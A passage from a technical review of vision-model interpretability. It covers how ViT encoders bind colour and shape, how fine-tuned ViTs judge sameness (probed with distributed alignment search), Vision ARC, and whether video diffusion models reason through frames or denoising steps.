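H is entropy, measured in bits. Each test image contained 18 objects, drawn from six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, so many objects shared a colour or shape. Without seeing the image, the uncertainty about which objects it contains is 39.9 bits. A probe's remaining error is used to estimate H(O | Z). A poor probe can only make this estimate too high, so the method tends to understate the binding information.

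In DINOv2-Large, the information lost from the summary vector is mostly about which colour goes with which shape. The best probe on the summary vector recovered 48.5% of this binding information, leaving 20.6 bits unresolved. A probe that could attend to the patch vectors recovered 92.2%, leaving 3.1 bits. Probes that only had to identify which colours and shapes were present removed about 91% of the baseline errors with either source.

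The form of the probe matters too. On the summary vector, a linear probe recovered only 14.3% of the binding information, and almost nothing beyond what the features alone would explain. A quadratic probe recovered 44.9%. Koishigarina and colleagues got 96% with linear probes, but they used a different encoder and scenes with two objects rather than 18, so the results may not conflict.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the encoder fixed and trains a single attention query over the final patch vectors. This is meant to distinguish information the encoder lacks from information lost when the patch vectors are combined into one. As the title indicates, localised binding information can be recovered from the patch vectors.

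Some of this binding requires little work from the encoder, because the patch already contains the object's colour and the encoder only has to add the shape. If an object is small enough to fit inside a patch, the shape is also there before the first layer. Huang and colleagues found that their probe's attention almost always went to the object's patch, which is consistent with binding by location. A comparison with raw patches would show how much of the 92.2% is due to the encoder. The backbone receives the bound features whether the encoder bound them or they were already together in the patch.

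An encoder that groups patches well does not necessarily bind attributes well. DINOv2-Large has a stronger same-object signal than CLIP, but when Huang and colleagues combined the summary vector with an average of the patches, CLIP held more binding information on both artificial datasets. On CLEVR, the figures were 68.1% for CLIP and 61.0% for DINOv2, after allowing for what the features alone explain. Giving CLIP images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its share on the coloured shapes from 47.7% to 56.4%.

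### How the evidence fares on the four tests

Experiments have established that probes can decode both grouping and binding from vision encoders. The control for grouping is the masked autoencoder, and the controls for binding are the bag-of-words encoders. Binding results also need to be compared with those from an untrained network, and the margin is smaller than the headline numbers suggest. In one experiment by Uselis and colleagues, probes recognised whole objects from an untrained image encoder's vectors 71% of the time, against 96% for CLIP. A random network scrambles an image but preserves some information about which colour was where.

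Existing experiments only partly show that models use this grouping and binding information. The shuffling experiment changes how well a new segmentation head outlines objects, and the object swaps change what a probe or a nearest-neighbour search returns, but neither tests whether a VLM's answers change. The swaps also edit the summary vector, which most VLMs discard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may find information that the model cannot access. The missing test would change the square's patch vectors from red to green and check whether a VLM's answer changes to match. Swapping features alone might not be enough, because studies of VLM internals suggest that the backbone relies heavily on position to keep objects apart.

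Pretrained encoders are weakest on new combinations. The 92.2% result from patch vectors comes from images with new sets of colours and shapes, but each coloured shape has its own probe, which needs training examples of that coloured shape. The result therefore does not test coloured shapes that were absent from training. The only clear successes on withheld objects come from the models trained from scratch.

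None of these experiments tests whether the encoder forms a bound object and then operates on it. Storing "red" and "square" together would make that possible, and fine-tuned ViTs that keep shape and colour in separate subspaces come closer to forming and using such objects. But a probe that reads both features from one vector can't show that a later layer uses the object as input.

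## How vision transformers compare objects

Judging whether two objects are the same is simpler than finding what is to the left of the circle, but both tasks involve relating two objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how ViTs judge sameness without a language model. They fine-tuned several encoders on the task, then intervened on the encoders' internal vectors.

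For years, researchers doubted that vision networks could learn to judge whether two objects are the same or different. Convolutional networks, the main type before ViTs, tended to memorise their training images and fail on new shapes. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned a CLIP-pretrained ViT on 6,400 images of paired squiggly outlines. It then averaged 97.8% accuracy on handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of objects, though one of the five training runs did much worse. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, later got convolutional networks to generalise too, using a training method that rewards generalising across tasks. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to how the networks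 were trained.

### The two tasks

In Lepori and colleagues' first task, discrimination, each image contains two objects on a white background. The answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. Sixteen shapes and sixteen colours make 256 possible objects, and the colour varies slightly from pixel to pixel, so comparing single pixels does not work.

The second task, relational match-to-sample (RMTS), comes from research on animals and children. Each image contains two pairs of objects, with one pair always in the top left corner. The answer is "same" if both pairs contain matching objects or if neither does. For example, the answer for two red squares in the corner and two blue circles elsewhere is "same", although the squares look nothing like the circles. Knowing whether one pair matches doesn't help predict the answer, because the other pair is equally likely to match or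 not, so the network has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgments.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Discrimination | RMTS | Photorealistic discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
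| None | none | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

CLIP and DINOv2 both scored at least 97% on new images in each task. The last column gives their accuracy on rendered scenes of everyday objects on a table, which they judged without further training. Guessing would give 50%, so only CLIP's learned concept of "same" transferred to these scenes.

### Attention within objects, then between them

Each layer of these ViTs has twelve attention heads, which are copies of the attention step with different weights. Lepori and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention from an object's patches goes to the same object, the other object in its pair, the other pair or the background. In CLIP, with the twelve layers numbered from 0, attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in RMTS. In RMTS, attention between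 the pairs peaks later. From layer 7 on, almost all the attention from object patches goes to background patches, where the network may store results. DINOv2 follows the same order in RMTS, with peaks at layers 3, 8 and 11.

The researchers call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage. The tasks call for this order, but attention patterns alone are weak evidence that the model is comparing objects. Each object in these images is only two patches across, so attention within an object is also short-range, and ViTs with a lot of pretraining tend to move from short-range to long-range attention anyway. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, found a similar progression in CLIP and DINO encoders that were only recognising icons. Features for colours and simple shapes came first, then those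 for objects such as fire, then those for abstract concepts such as "angry".

Models that show the two stages don't always perform better. The ImageNet model loosely shows them, but MAE beat it on RMTS even though MAE, like DINO, mixes short-range and long-range attention throughout. DINOv2 shows both stages on the photorealistic scenes but answers at chance.

### Distributed alignment search

To find out what the perceptual stage produces, Lepori and colleagues tried to change an object's colour inside the network without changing its shape. Ordinary activation patching can't do that if both properties are spread over the same entries of a vector. Suppose a vector with two entries stores colour as their average and shape as half their difference:

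- an orange cross has colour 3 and shape 1, so its vector is (4, 2)
- a brown star has colour 5 and shape 2, so its vector is (7, 3)

Copying the first entry of the star's vector into the cross's vector gives (7, 2), which changes both properties, to colour 4.5 and shape 2.5. A brown cross should be (6, 4), which copying entries can't produce because neither vector contains a 6.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of the vector space in which the property has entries of its own. It learns a rotation matrix R and a mask m of zeros and ones, and then computes

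h_new = Rᵀ[m ⊙ R h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R h_base]

The formula rotates both vectors, takes the masked entries from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R and m until the swaps change the network's answers as predicted.

The choice of images makes this a demanding test. Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, and the source image contains a brown star. The answer for both images is "different". If the edit transfers only the star's colour to the orange cross, the network should now represent two brown crosses and answer "same". If the edit instead copied the source image's answer, or the star's shape along with its colour, the answer would stay "different".

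In the early layers of CLIP, these swaps worked for both shape and colour, in both tasks. Swaps that took the property from the wrong object in the source image did not flip answers above chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the other encoders separated the two properties less cleanly.

These swaps are stronger evidence than edits that change only a probe's output, because they change the network's own answer. They also depend on the network grouping each object's patches. During training, the team shuffled which of the source object's four patches supplied each replacement, so the search could succeed only if all four carried information about the whole object. Li and colleagues found signs of such grouping in encoders without this fine-tuning.

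A known weakness of DAS is that its search is so free that it can find directions that change the answer even though the network does not normally use them. Lepori and colleagues took the recommended precaution of applying DAS only to the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, and they tested the swaps on new image pairs.

From layer 5 on, the swaps worked no better than chance. By then the network had apparently finished using the separate shapes and colours.

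### How abstract the comparison is

A general "same" operation would work on any two vectors, including ones that don't represent a real colour or shape. Lepori and colleagues tested this by writing invented vectors into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. If the operation is general, the network should answer "same" when the two vectors are identical and "different" when they aren't.

Adding the stored vectors of two real objects worked best, and averaging them worked somewhat less well. Drawing each entry separately from its usual range had limited success, and purely random vectors failed completely. The edits worked best in layers 2 and 3.

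The comparison therefore extends beyond the particular colours and shapes in training, but only to vectors that resemble real ones. In the encoder with four patches per object, the team wrote the same random vector into all four, whereas the sums and averages kept the natural differences between patches. This could have made the results for random vectors look worse, but it probably isn't the main reason for the failures, because results were broadly similar in a CLIP encoder whose patches are large enough to hold a whole object.

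### A direction for "same"

RMTS can test whether the network forms an intermediate judgment and then operates on it. The team trained a linear probe to read "same" or "different" from the vectors of one pair. The probe's weights define a direction for each judgment. If the network operates on this judgment, adding the "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair should make the rest of the network treat the pair as different.

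| Edited pair | Other pair | Original answer | Expected answer after adding "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Same | Different | Different | Same |

The same edit has to change the final answer in opposite directions, depending on the other pair. A vector that just pushed the output towards "different" would work in only one of the two rows.

In CLIP, the edit worked reliably at layer 5, where attention within pairs also peaks. Adding the direction that matched the pair's existing judgment made little difference. One direction worked for pairs with many different shapes and colours, so at this layer CLIP represents "same" separately from the objects being compared. DINOv2 gave similar results. The edit worked much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model. Doubling or halving its size helped little in DINO and the ImageNet model, the only two of the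 three where this was checked. All three still scored 87% or more on RMTS, so they must solve it some other way.

After layer 5, the probe still decoded the judgment almost perfectly, but the edit stopped working, probably because later layers had already used the judgment and stored the result elsewhere.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a ViT fine-tuned to count up to ten objects. In the last layers, probes read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. An auditor who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong layers. With three or four objects, the middle-layer edits moved the answer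 towards the source image's count but often did not reach it.

### What failure looks like at each stage

Lepori and colleagues also trained ViTs from scratch, with extra training goals that encourage each stage. At layer 3, the separation goal rewards the network for keeping shape in one half of each vector and colour in the other. The attention goal rewards some heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, in RMTS, between the pairs in layers 8 and 9. Training used only 32 of the 256 coloured shapes, each shape in two colours.

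| Task | Extra goals | Training images | New images | Unseen colour-shape combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Separation | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Attention | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Separation | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Attention | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
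| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal is enough for discrimination, but RMTS needs both. With separation alone, the network represents shape and colour in a usable form but barely learns to compare them, even on its training images. With the attention goal alone, it gets 66.1% of the training images right but performs at chance on new ones. It seems to have memorised particular pairs because it attends to the right places but lacks separate representations of shape and colour to compare there.

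A breakdown of the attention goal shows which part matters most. Without attention between the objects of a pair, RMTS accuracy stayed near chance whatever else the team added. Separation plus that one component reached 85.6%. (The same breakdown gives 91.4% for all the goals together, slightly below the 94.1% in the main results.)

A perceptual failure can also make a model compare objects on only one property. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a ViT from scratch on coloured, textured shapes and then showed it pairs that matched in colour but differed in shape and texture. It answered "same" for 85.6% of them, compared with 12.3% for a CLIP-pretrained ViT with the same fine-tuning. An auditor who tested only pairs that match or differ in every property would not notice the problem.

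The last column of the table matters most for compositional reasoning. Even with both goals, the network trained from scratch lost almost 17 points of RMTS accuracy on colour-shape combinations that were missing from training. CLIP, fine-tuned on the same 32 combinations, scored 98.0% on those and 98.3% on combinations left out of fine-tuning. But the 400 million captioned images CLIP was first trained on probably included many of the left-out combinations. The network trained from scratch is therefore the better test, and it generalised only partly.

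Across the six kinds of pretraining, encoders that represented shape and colour more separately also generalised better. This is a correlation over six models, and the images used to measure separation included some of the unseen combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes a related argument about pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and three generations of DINO. It trains a linear probe for each property and tests the probes on combinations they were not trained on.

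### Relations in encoders without this fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an encoder to judge sameness trains it for that specific question. The encoder in a VLM usually gets no such training, and in Gemma 4 it stayed frozen while the rest of the model was trained. So the results from fine-tuned ViTs show what the architecture can do with good pretrained features, but not that a VLM's encoder compares objects.

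Tartaglini and colleagues tested frozen CLIP with linear probes on its summary vector. On new objects of the kind used to train the probe, accuracy ranged from 81.9% for squiggles to 100% for photographs. On other kinds of objects, it was between 50% and 59%, except when probes transferred between textured shapes and photographs, where it was 90.4% in one direction and 70.6% in the other.

That is poor evidence of a general "same" in frozen CLIP, but a linear probe is also a poor way to look for one. If the summary vector were the sum of the two object vectors, a linear probe would give matching and non-matching pairs the same average score, for the same reason that it cannot detect whether two patches belong to one object. The probes' success on familiar kinds of objects therefore depends on something in the vector beyond the sum. A probe that can multiply object vectors would be a fairer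 test. Pretraining also appears to supply most of what the comparison needs, since CLIP reached nearly 100% on new objects after a single pass through the fine-tuning images, for every kind of object except squiggles.

Results on richer relations are mixed. *RelateAnything* (2026) trained a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features to tell whether two objects in a photograph are related. With object class held constant, the probe ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 73% of the time, compared with 70% for a baseline that used only the objects' geometry. Fine-tuning on relations did not help (72%). In a separate test on photographs of hands handling objects, features from the point of contact predicted the object at ten times the chance rate, but predicted the action no better than always guessing the most common one.

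Frozen encoders may do best at geometry. *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025) examines whether embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised ViT can distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image. According to its title, they can. A comparison learned on top of such features can still treat mirror images as the same. Tartaglini and colleagues' model, trained on squiggles, classified every mirror-image pair in one test set as "same", although that set used a single shape at different sizes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VLMs causally use information from the encoder to determine the order of objects.

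Some relations also require knowledge of the world. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO to match images that share a structure but have different contents. Both improved but still performed worse than a model built on a VLM. The paper attributes this gap to knowledge that comes with language.

### A similar order in VLMs

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave VLMs a different version of RMTS. The model sees two sample images labeled with a made-up name and must choose which of two new images should get the same name. One new image repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with different objects. The other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern.

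In the early backbone layers of Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, images with shared objects had more similar vectors than images with the same pattern. This reversed about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. It never reversed in the 0.8B model, whose choices were no better than chance. Lepori and colleagues found a similar order in ViTs, but the layers here belong to the language model. An encoder that processes images one at a time cannot match patterns across them, so the backbone must do this. The encoder could still have worked out the pattern within each image, which this experiment does not test.

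Minegishi and colleagues also looked for attention heads that the model's choice depends on. In Gemma 4 26B, switching off the three strongest reduced accuracy on direct answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 100% without them. These heads may only carry the chosen letter rather than compute the relation. The team found them by swapping activity between runs where the correct answer was A and runs where it was B, which would also pick out heads that only carry the letter. The strongest one is very close to the output, where such a head would be likely. Switching off the same three heads also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles with no letters to choose, by more than switching off random heads did. That is evidence against the letter explanation, though heads near the output could matter for many tasks without computing relations.

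## Puzzle solving in image and video models

A same-different judgement takes one or two comparisons, but many puzzles need a longer chain of steps, each building on the result of the one before. Language models can write such steps out in words. Researchers can test whether multi-step problems require a language model by using networks that take in a picture and produce another picture.

### Vision ARC

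The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, such as reflecting a shape or dropping loose cells to the bottom. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

Many ARC solvers convert the grids to text for a language model. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, instead treated each puzzle as turning one image into another. Their system, Vision ARC, scales each grid by a random whole number and places it at a random position on a 64×64-pixel canvas. A plain ViT with 18 million parameters splits the canvas into 2×2-pixel patches and predicts a colour for every pixel.

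Moving from single cells to the canvas raised accuracy from 43.0% to 54.5%, and more than half of that gain came from the random scaling. If every patch were a single cell, the network would process only ten different patches, one per colour. A 2-by-2 patch can hold 10,000 combinations of ten colours, which makes memorising harder.

Hu and colleagues trained the network from scratch on ARC data alone, using the 400 official training puzzles with 1,000 computer-generated examples added to each. The network used the same weights for every puzzle, apart from one learned vector per puzzle, called the task token. This token is the network's only information about which rule to apply.

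A new puzzle has no task token, so at test time the system starts from the trained network, adds a token with random values, and continues training on the puzzle's demonstrations and on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them. This takes about 70 seconds per puzzle on one GPU. The adapted network then processes the puzzle's test grid in 510 random placements, and the system submits the two most common answers, since ARC allows two attempts.

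A single ViT solved 54.5% of the 400 evaluation puzzles in ARC-1, the original version. Combining the ViT with a convolutional network gave the better-known figure of 60.4%, which matches the reported human average of 60.2%. The best human score is 98%. On the harder ARC-2, the same combination scored 11.1%. Voting accounts for a good part of these scores, since a single prediction from one placement of the grid was right only 35.9% of the time.

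Vision ARC did better than some language models and worse than others. In the paper's comparison, GPT-5 scored 44.0% on ARC-1, Grok-4 scored 66.7%, and a custom system built on Grok-4 scored 79.6%. Those scores date from November 2025, and developers have since replaced both models, so they are little evidence of how far ahead language models are now. Vision ARC still shows that a small network with no language training can solve more than half the puzzles.

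In Vision ARC, each patch's vector has to carry both the contents of the patch and the rule. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) splits these between workspace tokens, which represent the grid, and controller tokens, which represent the rule. The controller tokens are the learned task token and one token per demonstration, which the network computes from the difference between the "after" and "before" grids. Each layer runs ordinary attention, then a restricted attention step in which a workspace token can attend only to itself, its eight neighbours and the controller tokens. In the restricted step, information from distant parts of the grid can reach a workspace token only through the controller tokens.

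With the same training and testing procedure, this raised the single-model score from 54.5% to 56.6%. Liu and Shang also widened the ordinary ViT to match the new network's 28 million parameters, and it scored 53.6%. The combined system reached 62.6% on ARC-1 and 13.5% on ARC-2.

The gain is small but seems to come from the design. It does not show that the controller tokens contain the rule, because patches can still exchange any information through the ordinary attention step. Liu and Shang acknowledge that their theoretical argument does not establish this either. A good test would be to run the network on the grid from one training puzzle with the controller tokens from another, and check whether it applies the second puzzle's rule.

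### Whether test-time training counts as reasoning

Solving an ARC puzzle means finding the rule and then applying it. Suppose the first demonstration has three columns, and a red cell moves from the left column to the right. The rule could be to mirror the grid, to shift everything two columns, or to push every cell to the right edge. In the second demonstration, a blue cell in the middle column stays where it is, so of these three rules only mirroring fits both demonstrations.

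A person might rule out the other two explanations one at a time. Test-time training instead adjusts the network's weights until it reproduces both outputs. An optimiser outside the network carries out most of the search for the rule, and in that sense the system is fitting the outputs.

Test-time training involves more than memorising, because the network has to produce the right output for a grid that was not in its training data. Countless functions fit the two to four examples, and which one the network learns depends on its architecture and earlier training. When Hu and colleagues skipped the earlier training, which used different puzzles, the network solved 26.4% of the puzzles with test-time training alone, about half the usual score.

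Once test-time training ends, the ViT applies the rule to the new grid in a single pass, with no loop and no text. Vision ARC is therefore good evidence that a ViT can carry out transformations that combine colours, shapes and positions, but much weaker evidence that it can discover an unfamiliar rule from examples. A deployed VLM's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so it has to find any rule in the forward pass.

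RoSeViT moves a little of the rule-finding into the forward pass, through tokens it computes from the demonstrations. These tokens are probably crude summaries. If the network averages the differences over the grid, a puzzle that only moves cells will barely change the average.

### Chain-of-frames

Unlike a single image, a video has room for intermediate steps. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, could use those steps to solve puzzles. Given a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, Veo 3 generated an eight-second video. In one task, a red circle had to slide along the white path of a maze to a green circle. Veo 3 had not been trained specifically for mazes. With ten attempts per maze, it solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

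The researchers called this "chain-of-frames" reasoning, by analogy with the chain of thought a language model writes out. The analogy describes the model's output, since a video of a circle moving through a maze shows the moves in order, whatever order the model worked them out in. The results were uneven. Veo 3 could complete visual analogies based on a change of colour or size, but it scored below chance on reflections and rotations. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, the wording of the prompt changed the success rate by 40 to 64 percentage points.

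*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a less favourable assessment. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and path-following. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The best model, Sora 2, averaged 1.72. The study found that Veo 3 could handle short, local steps but failed on long plans and strict rules, and concluded that video models were "not yet ready as standalone zero-shot reasoners".

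The average is a poor measure of reasoning because it includes qualities such as visual stability. One model, Kling, scored 2.43 for stability and 0.01 for following the instruction. No model scored above 0.59 on instruction-following, so using that score alone would have led to a harsher judgment. The ranking of the models means little because the test had only 59 problems and an automatic grader.

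Newer generators also did poorly on small samples of multi-step puzzles in *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Even with lenient grading, Seedance 2.5 solved at most 20% of any set and Veo 3.1 at most 5%.

### Chain-of-steps

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. In the standard design, each step processes all the frames together, and every frame can attend to every other, including later ones. The end of a maze video can therefore take shape before the middle.

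Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the reasoning happens along these denoising steps, and they call it "chain-of-steps". Their main subject is a version of the open model Wan2.2 that its developers tuned on reasoning videos. To follow its progress, they needed to see what the model was heading towards while the video was still mostly noise. At noise level s, the model works on a mixture of the clean video x₀ and pure noise x₁:

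x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁

The network's output v is an estimate of x₁ − x₀. Subtracting s·v from the mixture therefore gives an estimate of the finished video:

x̂₀ = x_s − s·v

For example, a single number could be 1 if the route passes through a given cell of the maze and 0 otherwise. If the true value is 1, the noise is −1 and s is 0.8, the mixture is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A perfect network outputs −2, and the estimate is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. Real models apply the formula to compressed video, and a decoder turns the estimate into a picture.

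In the maze example, the first decoded pictures show several faint routes at once. Over the following steps, the wrong ones fade until one route to the target remains. Other examples show a robot taking two paths, or circles of several sizes drawn on top of each other. The researchers found this kind of overlap in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected. Most of the others were easier tasks in which the model went straight to one solution.

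Uncertainty alone can produce overlapping routes. Training minimises squared error, so an uncertain network's best estimate is the average of the possible answers. If two routes are equally likely, a cell that lies on only one of them gets the value 0.5, and both routes appear faintly. Any uncertain diffusion model should do this, whether or not it goes on to compare the routes. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates make sense as solutions, unlike ordinary blur, and that the tuned model shows more of them than general video generators do. This is evidence that the model has narrowed the options to sensible ones, but not that the later steps evaluate them.

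The noise test is more direct. When the team replaced all the frames with random noise at a single denoising step, the model's score on a video reasoning benchmark fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. The score fell much less when they replaced a single frame with noise at every step.

The comparison is uneven because the first condition corrupts more, as the paper notes. Each step passes the noisy video to the next, so replacing all of it erases whatever the model has worked out so far. This would happen even if the model were drawing a landscape, with no puzzle to solve. The small effect of corrupting one frame is more informative. The model could recover the missing information from other frames, whereas if it computed each frame from the one before, ruining one should also ruin those that follow. This is good evidence against strict frame-by-frame computation in models that denoise all frames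 together.

The same study used a form of activation patching on a task where the model had to pick out one of two objects. During the first denoising step, the researchers swapped a single layer's internal vectors between two runs. Swapping one of the middle layers, roughly 15 to 35 out of 40, could reverse which object the model picked. So the model had largely settled the choice of object within the first step, through computation in that step's layers. This complicates the claim that reasoning unfolds from step to step, at least for finding an object.

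### Why more denoising steps do not help

If denoising steps carry out a chain of reasoning, longer problems should benefit from more steps. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, using videos of balls bouncing in a box. A formula directly gives the position of a single ball at any time, but with five balls, each collision changes which collisions come next, so the model has to work through them in order.

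The standard model's errors grew with video length when there were five balls, but not when there was one. Using more denoising steps helped up to about 50, but going as far as 200 brought no consistent benefit. Adding layers to the network helped more than making the layers wider. Generating the video in short blocks from start to finish also helped.

The paper also proves that extra steps should not help in such cases. As in the maze calculation above, when only one video is correct, a perfect network recovers it in one evaluation at any noise level, so the remaining steps add nothing. The network has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a fixed number of layers cannot work through arbitrarily long chains of collisions.

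The proof assumes a network that is exact or very nearly exact. The overlapping routes in Wang and colleagues' pictures show that real models are often uncertain at first, so their later steps can still reduce that uncertainty. Chain-of-steps can therefore fairly describe how a model settles on an answer, but the bouncing-ball results suggest that it does not provide step-by-step computation that grows with the problem.

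### Generating frames in causal order

ViDecide supplies that computation by generating the video one segment at a time. Each segment depends on the finished segments before it, and the model ends the video by producing a frame with a red border. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with jointly denoising a whole fixed-length video, using the same training data and budget. They also included an existing method that generates a fixed-length video by starting serially and then switching to joint denoising.

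A video counts as a success only if every move is legal and the last frame shows the goal. In FlowFree, the player connects matching colours without crossing lines. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| Model and puzzles | Joint | Serial, then joint | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-5B, FlowFree | 1.1% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B, Sokoban | 50.8% | 75.7% | 83.0% |
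| Wan2.2-5B, six planning tasks | 22.3% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| Wan2.2-5B, robot block-moving | 42.6% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Small model from scratch, FlowFree | 0.0% | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| Small model from scratch, Sokoban | 8.8% | 56.4% | 73.8% |

Unlike the joint model, the frame-by-frame model works serially and chooses when to stop. The middle column helps separate the effects of these two differences, because it shows that working serially at first recovers most of the gain even when the length is fixed. On robot videos, segments of eight frames did slightly better than single frames (73.9%), probably because one robot movement lasts about eight frames.

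The table omits mazes because every method solved over 98% of them after training. The walls of a maze never change, so a network can work out all parts of the route together, whereas each push in Sokoban changes which pushes are possible next. This difference largely reconciles the two studies, because Wang and colleagues' clearest example of chain-of-steps is a maze, the kind of puzzle that joint denoising can handle.

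The two studies also agree about what happens within a segment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model decides on its next move in the early denoising steps, while the picture is still mostly noise, so they shifted training towards those steps. With their setting, a noise level that would have been 0.5 becomes 0.91. The shift raised success from 46.8% to 77.9% on FlowFree and from 2.6% to 73.9% on the robot tasks. The model therefore works through the sequence of moves from frame to frame, and decides each move early in denoising.

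The frame-by-frame model also generalised to larger puzzles. Its Sokoban training included up to three boxes, but it solved 51% of puzzles with four boxes and 37% with five, compared with 0% and 2% for the joint model. Further training on corrections of its own mistakes raised the frame-by-frame model's results to 74% and 54%. Changes of layout were harder. When the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time, had four positions instead of three, the frame-by-frame model succeeded 2% of the time, and the version with longer segments 18%.

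### The text prompt as a confound

Most of these generators also process text. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and *OpenCoF* (2026) describes how every block of a typical video transformer lets the image positions attend to them. Many commercial systems first have a language model rewrite the prompt. If that language model has access to the picture, it can solve the puzzle and put the solution in the new prompt, so that the generator only has to draw it.

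*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) presents a prompt rewriter that deliberately leaves the reasoning to a VLM and the rendering to the video model. This division of work makes benchmark gains hard to interpret. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) points out that rewriting a prompt can improve the same scores that other researchers cite as evidence of reasoning. Its control replaces the written reasoning with filler of the same length.

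Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the service they used to run Veo 3 also includes a rewriter, and that the solution to a Sudoku probably came from it. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have supplied Veo 3's solutions to those tasks, provided it was no better at them than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

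Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the confound directly in *Pixel is All You Need*. They printed questions on a picture with an empty answer box and gave every model the same instruction to complete the task shown. The questions ranged from copying a word to arithmetic and general knowledge.

| Generator | Fixed instruction | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
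| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The last two columns show that the answers came from the rewriter. The first column is harder to interpret because the image models failed even to copy a visible word, so they may not have understood what to do with the box. Chu and colleagues therefore trained four image generators on the tasks. The models learned to copy with 80% to 93% accuracy, but their accuracy on arithmetic and general knowledge stayed between 0% and 2%, even for questions from their training data.

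The text encoder's output can also contain the right answer without the generator using it. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the researchers decoded the vectors that the text encoder passes to the generator. For 140 of 150 general-knowledge questions, the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens, but the generator wrote none of these answers.

How much this undermines the puzzle results depends on what the text component receives. A text encoder given only the words "move the circle to the target" can supply the goal, much as the question identifies the circle in the coloured-shapes example, but it cannot supply the route, which depends on the maze. Zhang and colleagues' models receive a task description and the first picture, so the video network has to find the moves unless the description states them. Human-written prompts can also reveal part of the solution. In Guo and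 colleagues' study, experts turned the written reasoning for each problem into instructions for a video, although they avoided direct hints at the answer.

Removing text altogether is the cleanest solution. Chu and colleagues trained diffusion models of 7.6 to 458 million parameters from scratch, using only pictures as input and output. The question is printed in the picture, and the model writes its answer on the same picture. One version produces the answer directly, while the other adds one intermediate step at a time, using each new picture as the input for the next step.

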